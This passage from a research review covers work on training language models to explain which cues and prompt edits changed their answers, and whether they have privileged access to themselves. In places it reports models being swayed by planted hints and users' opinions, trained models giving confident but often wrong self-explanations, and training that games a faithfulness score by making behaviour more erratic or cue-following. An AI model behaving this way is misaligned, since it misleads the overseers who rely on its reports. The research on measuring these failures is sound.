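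With the related questions that a language model had written, simulators' accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and on the exam questions it didn't rise at all. Training on cues didn't help with these questions either. One experiment suggests why. Hase and Potts moved the cue into the counterfactual, so the model had to describe in advance how it would respond to a cue it hadn't seen. It could only guess which of the six cues to discuss, and a wrong guess gave the simulator no useful information. The same difficulty arises with any open-ended set of questions when the model doesn't know which changes a reader has in mind. Cues also make the simulator's job unusually easy. Every question had just two options, so once the model reports that the cue changed its answer, only one other answer is possible.

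Cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect, were also a problem. They changed Qwen3-235B's answers almost as often as ordinary cues did (18 per cent of the time, compared with 22). Training raised the model's score from 34 to 72 per cent on ordinary cues, but only from 53 to 57 per cent on the dissuading ones. Hase and Potts trained the model on the same four dissuading cues that they used in the test, and it learned the training examples perfectly but didn't apply what it had learned to new questions. They suspect that negation is the cause, since language models have long had trouble with it.

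### Training on CHIVE's experiments

Karvonen and colleagues trained models on a much wider range of causes, using the experiments from their CHIVE pipeline. Each model was shown one of its own past responses and asked, yes or no, whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed its behaviour. The correct answer came from running the model on the edited prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on about 40,000.

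Claude Opus had run the investigations of Qwen3-8B, so the small model might have improved just by learning from a stronger one. The researchers had the larger model investigate itself to rule this out in its case.

They then tested both models on planted cues, which the training hadn't targeted. The cues were either a user's opinion about who was at fault in a personal dispute or hints on exam questions. The table shows how often each model said removing the cue would change its answer. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 read the same transcripts and answered the same questions.

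| | Opinion, when it mattered | Opinion, when it didn't | Exam hint, when it mattered | Exam hint, when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8 on Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
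| Opus 4.8 on Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

At first, the small model answered yes to everything and the large one answered yes to almost nothing. Both learned to distinguish the cases, though the large model still answered yes too rarely. Its probabilities ranked the cases much better than its yes/no answers did.

On new CHIVE investigations, both trained models came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8 in AUROC, even on transcripts from a different source, an automated tool designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the researchers put back the claims that their quality filters had removed, the trained models scored 0.015 and 0.033 higher than Opus. Their advantage was greatest where the mechanism behind the behaviour was vague.

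Predicting the effect of an edit is of little use to someone who can run it. A user would rather ask "Why did you do that?" and hear about a cause they hadn't thought of. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained the models to write reports on whole investigations, including the causes, the supporting experiments and the rejected hypotheses. For example, the report on Gemma's randomNum error attributes it to the two parameter names together, because Gemma usually got the range right when only one of them had been replaced. The report also rejects the surrounding animation code as a cause, because Gemma still made the mistake 93 per cent of the time when it saw the function alone.

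When asked why it had given an answer, Qwen3.5-397B was better after this training at blaming the cue only when the cue had mattered, and its accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.68 (Opus 4.8 scored 0.64). Qwen3-8B didn't improve. It learned to blame the user's opinion more often, whether or not the opinion had mattered. The rate rose from about 1 per cent in both cases to 84 per cent when the opinion had mattered and 82 per cent when it hadn't. On new investigations, the trained models gave the confident, often wrong explanations that helped weak simulators and misled strong ones.

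The training data may explain part of the difference. A yes/no label records a measured result, while a report contains the investigator's interpretation, which can be wrong. The yes/no question also names the edit to consider, whereas a model writing a report has to find the cause itself.

### Explaining a model that has changed

Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour. Suppose a model answers A when a hint is present and B when it isn't, so its training label is that removing the hint would change its answer. If the training happens to make the model answer B in both cases, the label is no longer true, and a model that has learned it well will describe how it behaved before training.

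In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour, with a penalty for letting its other answers drift from the original. Its behaviour still drifted a little. On questions where the explanations of its old and new behaviour disagreed, the model gave the new one 79 per cent of the time for exam hints, 82 per cent for personal disputes and 63 per cent for requests it might refuse. A model that had merely memorised its labels should have given the old one. The researchers call this link between explanations and current behaviour *introspective coupling*. Without the penalty, behaviour drifted much further and the model described its original behaviour better than its current behaviour.

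The researchers also tested whether the model's behaviour had simply become easier to explain. They trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B on the changed model's explanations and behaviour. This copy matched the changed model's explanations 78.5 per cent of the time, while the changed model matched its own about 88 per cent. They also patched activations at many points in the network. Patches that shifted the changed model's answer tended to shift its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the explanation depends on some of the same computation as the answer.

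The coupling survives a fair amount of error in the labels. When the researchers updated the labels throughout training and randomly made a fixed share of them wrong, coupling appeared if at least 70 per cent were right and collapsed at 60 per cent or less. But it also appeared when every explanation came from Llama 3.1 8B, whose explanations agreed with Qwen's on only 53 per cent of questions. The accuracy of Qwen's explanations still fell, from 88 to 69 per cent. Another model's mistakes may do less harm than random ones because they follow a pattern. Guo and colleagues accept that agreement between labels and behaviour doesn't fully explain when coupling occurs.

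The explanations also mostly stayed accurate when other training changed the model's behaviour. Alongside the explanation training, the researchers taught the model answers to nonsense questions without showing it an explanation for any of them. It correctly explained the effect of a hint on 90.5 per cent of these questions, and on 79.8 per cent of nonsense questions it had never seen. A developer who runs explanation training alongside other training might therefore not need to update the explanations as the model's behaviour changes. However, the researchers trained each model to explain only one kind of cue and tested it on the same kind.

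### Do models know something that observers can't?

People seem to have a special way of knowing their own states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) introduces this idea, called *privileged access*, by noting that you can tell you are hungry without watching yourself eat. A language model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that an outside observer can't. A correct self-report isn't enough to show privileged access. For example, models can sometimes report their own sampling temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, but another model can infer it just as well from the same text.

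The standard test trains the target model and a different model on the same data about the target. If the target predicts itself better, it must be using something that isn't in the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that in 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues found such an advantage when models predicted their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Binder's team found no such advantage when the task was to predict whether a cue had mattered.

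Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* that a model can have an advantage in predicting how hints affect its own answers. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to say how Qwen's answer to an exam question would change without a hint. Qwen was exactly right 83.4 per cent of the time and Llama 58.1 per cent. Karvonen and colleagues then tested the same two models on CHIVE's claims, with each model predicting both itself and the other. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model did.

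| Study | What the other model had to go on | Task | Advantage for the target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | The same training data | Predict the target's behaviour in hypothetical situations | Yes |
| Binder and colleagues | The same training data | Predict whether a cue mattered | None |
| Li and colleagues | The same training data | Predict the answer without a hint | 25 points |
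| Mayne and colleagues | No data about the target | Explain a classification, without special training | 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG |
| Karvonen and colleagues | The same 23,944 training examples | Predict the effects of many kinds of edit | None |

The result from Mayne and colleagues is the hardest to compare with the others. When they swapped explanations between models, the other model was explaining its own answer and had never studied the target. It might have explained the target equally well if it had trained on a few thousand of the target's decisions. Their result shows that a model's explanation contains information specific to that model, but it doesn't rule out an observer learning the same information.

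The conflict between Li and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues is sharper. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure what explains it, but they suggest that these effects may be fragile, or that a more varied task needs more data. In the second case, both models would first have to learn what the target tends to do, and any private information would become useful only after that.

The difference between the tasks may also matter. For full marks in Li and colleagues' study, a model had to name the answer Qwen would give without the hint. Qwen could do this by answering the question again, while Llama had to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls Qwen's method *self-simulation* and notes that it would let a model pass the standard test without needing a representation of its own workings. Many CHIVE claims concern features of a long response, which are much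 harder to simulate internally.

Other results from Li and colleagues suggest that a model's similarity to the target matters more than whether it is the target itself. They trained several models to describe what activates particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B. Two close relatives, Llama 3 8B and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, scored 77, about the same as the 76 for Llama 3.1 8B itself. Qwen3-8B scored 70. Llama 3.1 70B, which is far more capable, scored only 64, but this rose to 74 after the researchers fitted a translation between its activations and the target's. Part of the similar models' advantage therefore seems to come from using the same internal format as the target.

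Other evidence is just as divided. *Me, Myself, and π*, a 2026 benchmark paper, reports privileged access in leading models, although its results don't transfer simply between models or tasks. *Can LLMs Introspect?* found that, on the tasks it examined, a very simple predictor that used only the numbers representing the input words did as well as the models. Those tasks can't demonstrate introspection, because the predictor has no access to what happens inside the network.

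An explanation can be faithful without privileged access. A cross-trained model that predicts the target equally well is just as useful to an auditor, and perhaps safer, since it has no part in the behaviour under investigation. Privileged access would matter most for questions that nobody can settle by editing the prompt, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so.

### What happens to the score under training

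A test can stop measuring what it used to measure once models train to pass it. For example, explanations may come to suit one particular simulator. In Hase and Potts's method, the copy keeps rewriting the reasoning until one simulator predicts correctly, which favours wording that works on that simulator even if it would help no one else. This risk seems small with cues, because the rewritten reasoning includes a plain English statement that the cue changed the answer. Training with rewriting also worked with either of two simulators. Reinforcement learning was more sensitive to the choice of simulator, and gave very weak results with most of the ones they tried.

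Success with each simulator separately doesn't show that explanations trained for one would help the other. Developers can check this directly by scoring the explanations with simulators that took no part in the training, including people. These simulators should vary in ability. Karvonen and colleagues' reports improved the weakest simulators' predictions but misled Opus 4.8, so a developer who tested the reports only with weak simulators would have counted the training as a success.

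Training may also change the model's behaviour to fit the score, and the evidence for this is more direct. On two of the four datasets with related questions, Hase and Potts found that simulators improved because the model's answers had become more predictable. The simulator that never saw the reasoning improved too. In those cases, the score rose although the explanations had not improved.

Rewarding a model for uplift, as Mayne and colleagues suggest doing with NSG, can encourage more erratic behaviour. Suppose simulators are right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 80 per cent with them, for an NSG of 33 per cent. If the model becomes more erratic, and accuracy without explanations falls to 50 per cent while accuracy with them stays at 80 per cent, the NSG rises to 60 per cent. The explanations allow no better predictions than before, but the model has become harder to predict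 without them.

Hase and Potts ran into a version of this problem. Reasoning can correct a simulator's prediction only when that prediction would otherwise have been wrong, and with cues that usually means the cue changed the model's answer. Giving these cases a large weight therefore rewards the model both for disclosing the influence and for being influenced. Weights above 5 could make the model follow cues more often, and lower weights could make it follow them less often. They chose 5 because it kept the rate of cue-following roughly constant in large enough models.

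Developers can limit such changes by keeping the rest of the model's behaviour fixed. Hase and Potts mixed the model's answers to the counterfactual questions into its training data. With Guo and colleagues' penalty, about 86 per cent of the model's answers stayed the same during training, both with and without the hint, compared with about 54 per cent without the penalty. Karvonen and colleagues tried a similar penalty, which preserved Qwen3-8B's ordinary behaviour almost perfectly but didn't improve the model's predictions about itself.

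Sometimes the developer wants the behaviour to change. Li and colleagues suggest training models to behave as their explanations say they do, since an explanation may describe the right way to decide even when it is inaccurate. For example, training GPT-3.5 to ignore gender when it compares candidates for a nursing job would make its choices fairer and its explanations, which never mentioned gender, more accurate. It wouldn't make the explanation of the original choice true. A score measured only after training can't show whether the explanations or the behaviour changed, so the developer also needs to run the same edits on the model from before training.
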